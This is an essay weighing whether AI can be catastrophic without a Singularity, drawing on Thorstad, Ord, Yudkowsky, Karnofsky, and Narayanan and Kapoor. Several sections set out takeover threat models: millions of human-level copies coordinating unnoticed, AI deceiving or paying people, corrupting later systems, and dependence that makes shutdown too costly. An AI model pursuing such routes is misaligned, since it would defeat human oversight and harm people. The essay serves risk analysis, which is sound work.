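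A rapid rise in AI's abilities could be almost as worrying if it then levels off as if it continues. Suppose a government needs three years to pass a law and start enforcing it, and AI goes from a useful assistant to a better hacker than any human in one year. The law will come too late whether AI then levels off or becomes a thousand times more capable. The abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position. It describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but considers it credible that self-improvement could change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

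Thorstad objects to replacing the strong version of the claim with a weak one. In a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he calls the weak version "an entirely different claim that needs an entirely different discussion". He thinks some people use the word "weak" to back away from their earlier claims. He has a point, because evidence for modest growth does not support the older prediction of machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. But that prediction did not always assume extreme speed, since Chalmers allowed decades for each step. And if the weak version is true and dangerous, it doesn't matter for safety that people used to defend a stronger one.

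### A decade of progress every year

Ord gives reasons to think infinite growth is harder to achieve than many economic models suggest, but he does not conclude that self-improvement is safe. Even if the shape of growth did not change, research running ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year.

Ord gives several reasons why such a speed-up would be dangerous. If progress were ten times faster, for example, a company six months ahead of its rival would have a lead worth five years of ordinary progress, which might be enough to dominate everyone else. If it released a new model every six months, each would be five years' progress beyond the last, so society would have little chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. Safety research, discussion inside companies and public understanding might not speed up as much as the development of new abilities.

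He also worries that a single AI with harmful goals could deliberately corrupt all later systems. This danger depends less on speed than on how much work people delegate without checking it.

A tenfold speed-up is still hypothetical, and far above the twofold one that Davidson estimated for Anthropic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers an even faster case, in which AI drives a century of technological progress in a few years. The dangers it lists include new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI. People could use obedient machines to build the weapons or suppress their opponents, so neither danger requires a machine to rebel.

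### Limits that are too high to help

Chollet argued that bottlenecks and other counter-reactions would stop self-improvement from running away. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky agrees that even the smartest mind could not expand faster than light and would eventually run out of matter and usable energy. But he says it is a fallacy to infer from such limits that there is nothing to worry about, and he calls this "bounded, therefore harmless". He gives the example of a supernova, whose heat is finite but still too great for a fireproof suit to protect anyone.

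Yudkowsky calls a related mistake "precedented, therefore harmless". An example is arguing that supernovas are nothing new because hydrogen bombs also release huge amounts of heat, and governments have managed to control those. He thinks Chollet makes this mistake in saying that civilization has been improving itself for a long time and that better brains would not change the process. Two feedback loops can differ so much in speed that people can manage one and not the other.

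Yudkowsky argues that we have to compare a limit with what it would take to cause a catastrophe. Some limits are clearly too high to prevent one. Landauer's limit, for example, allows for a machine thousands of times faster than a brain on the same power. Other limits concern abilities that an attacker may not need, since a hacker can break into a power company without forecasting next month's weather. But someone who argues that machines will never be much better than a team of human experts is not committing the fallacy, because that limit might be low enough to prevent a catastrophe.

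### Human-level machines in large numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that even human-level machines could defeat humanity if they tried, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside whether they would try.

His argument depends on how many copies people could run. Training a system takes far more computation than running it for a day or a year. Suppose that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations, and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to work at human speed. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computation used for training could support:

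10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million copies for a year

If training took a year, the company could therefore run about 300 million copies on the same chips as soon as it finished. These inputs are only illustrative, but even if each copy needed 100 times as much computation, the company could run three million, more than the number of active troops in any country's armed forces. Karnofsky concludes that a hostile population of machines with human-like skills would be "a civilization-level problem" if it were about as large as the human population. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, summarise his concern as an AI "population explosion" that could outpace human decision-making.

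A large population of AIs would not automatically be powerful. The Effective Altruism Forum post *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* questions whether people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new AI workers within about a year, or have much use for them outside certain kinds of office work. It still describes an AI takeover as plausible, and suggests that the argument probably doesn't need so many copies.

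The copies would also have to work together without people noticing. This might be easier for them than for humans, because they could share goals and communicate quickly. But they would share weaknesses too, so a trick that exposed one copy might expose them all. Any copies that remained loyal to their developers could report the others.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that acts in the physical world by designing its own biological machinery, so it no longer needs most of the human economy. Developing that machinery would probably take many experiments. Machines of roughly human ability could use simpler methods, such as paying or deceiving people, as human criminals do.

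*The Problem* says that AI is so dangerous because its progress does not stop at the human level, and that systems with human-level generality are likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. A LessWrong commenter replies that the argument for a takeover becomes much more complicated if human-level systems exist for several years first. People could use those systems to find security flaws and monitor more capable AI. A large population of human-level machines could therefore be a threat or a defence, depending on whether people can trust them.

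### Thorstad's case for different priorities

Thorstad thinks doubts about the Singularity should weaken the best-known argument for existential risk from AI, which he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In that argument, intelligence grows so quickly that one system gets far ahead of everyone else and becomes the world's only decision-maker. If its goals conflict with human interests, people can no longer stop it.

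Thorstad commends attempts to argue for the risk without a Singularity, but thinks those who make them have more to prove. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals have time to compete with it and people have time to learn how it behaves. If AI has only ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money and influencing people, they have to show how these could destroy humanity or permanently take away its potential. He notes that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that.

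The nuclear comparison shows how high the standard is, but a hostile AI, unlike nuclear weapons, might look for survivors or sabotage their attempts to rebuild. Thorstad could fairly answer that this assumes without proof that the AI would still have working computers, electricity and machinery after such a disaster.

He adds that a distant threat is less urgent. Safety methods for today's AI may be useless for whatever replaces it, just as methods for the rule-based systems of the past might not help with neural networks. Future generations will also know more and have more money to spend on the problem. But even if AI grows slowly, the threat may not be distant if AI is already close to dangerous. The proofs and research agents of 2026 make it harder to assume that many decades are left to prepare.

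Thorstad thinks the question matters in practice mainly because it affects how people spend money. In the interview, he says philanthropists have moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and perhaps billions, towards AI safety and away from programmes that save a life for about $5,000. He would give more to fighting poverty and preventable disease, and would like AI safety to pay more attention to problems such as military uses of AI. The host of Into AI Safety replies that AI safety received only about $180 million in 2024 by his estimate, compared with $150 billion of private investment in AI. Thorstad answers that people who want to do the most good still have to ask where the next dollar would help most.

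The Singularity also affects how much preventing extinction is worth to people who care mainly about the distant future. Suppose there is a 20% risk of extinction in every century, forever. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk would add only one. If the risk instead falls to 1 in 50,000 after this century, removing this century's risk adds 10,000 centuries. Thorstad says that people who expect such a fall usually believe a very intelligent AI will protect humanity, so they are relying on the Singularity. He thinks the present risk is much lower than 20%. But this argument would give people alive today little reason to ignore a risk that high, because it could kill them.

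### Time for ordinary safeguards

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect even very capable AI to change the world gradually. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies still have to build useful products with it, and people have to change how they work. When factory owners replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained little until they redesigned their factories decades later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes can kill people, because users and regulators will demand evidence of safety.

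Narayanan and Kapoor think this leaves time for the kinds of safeguards that already protect other complicated systems. Companies can audit and monitor AI, give each system access only to what it needs, and install automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. They want governments to make society more resilient to attacks and accidents. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

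The strongest reason to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor is that dangerous uses of AI may spread faster than useful ones. A criminal can use a new system without the testing and staff training that a hospital needs. AI companies can also use a new model for their own research before anyone outside has seen it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders will also have AI, and can use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Which side benefits more may differ between fields. A software company can send out a repair within hours, but nobody can update the human immune system that quickly.

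Adoption also affects how easily people can switch AI off. Sienicki and Sienicki regard shutdown as an effective safeguard when people can detect the danger, find the systems responsible and stop them without causing greater harm. If banks, hospitals and power companies depend on those systems, stopping them could do so much damage that nobody dares to. Slow adoption gives people time to prepare, but it can end in the same dependence. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend independent backups, people who still know how to do the work, and regular tests of switching over to these.

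### What each side has to assume

| | For AI without god-like ability to cause a catastrophe | For ordinary safeguards to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Dangerous abilities arrive faster than security and laws can adapt | Smaller failures come first and leave time to learn from them |
| Copies | There is enough compute to run a great many, and they share a goal | Compute is scarce, or people can use some copies to monitor others |
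| Physical world | AI can act through existing machines and through people it pays or deceives | The most dangerous actions need materials or permission that people can refuse |
| Human response | People notice too late, disagree or cannot afford to switch AI off | People notice in time and have backups that work |

The assumptions in the middle column mostly concern a takeover by AI. A person who uses AI to help build a weapon may need only one copy of the AI and no rebellion. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a system with limited abilities can have very large effects if enough organisations use it or it controls something important. Greater intelligence can make these dangers worse, but it isn't their only source.

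Human response is the hardest assumption to judge because it depends on decisions that people have not made yet. A forecast that society will adapt could make adaptation less likely if governments conclude from it that they don't need to act.

### Which limits would reduce which dangers

A low limit on AI's ability would most reduce the danger from a machine that can outthink all of humanity or invent weapons nobody else can understand. If AI never gets much better than human experts, people have a better chance of recognising its plans and defending themselves. But Karnofsky's argument would still apply, because limiting the ability of each copy would not limit how many copies there are. Misuse and gradual disempowerment would also remain possible.

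Slow progress would reduce the danger of surprise and make it harder for one company or machine to get far ahead. It would also give people more time, if they use it, for the measures Karnofsky recommends in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, such as research on giving AI the right goals, standards for detecting dangerous abilities, and better security against the theft of AI systems. If progress is not naturally slow, governments could try to slow it. Ord mentions monthly limits on capability increases and compulsory pauses at certain levels. Slowness helps less against disempowerment, because people may not notice a loss of control that takes decades.

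If AI needs experiments, it will take longer to develop new weapons, and people may notice the laboratories and materials involved. That delay and visibility offer little protection against attacks that use existing knowledge, such as hacking or spreading false information. The need for human cooperation protects against more kinds of danger, because people can refuse to help. But that protection weakens as robots take over physical work and organisations let AI act without asking. Even requiring a person to approve every important action does little good if that person gets hundreds of requests a day and has no time to read them.
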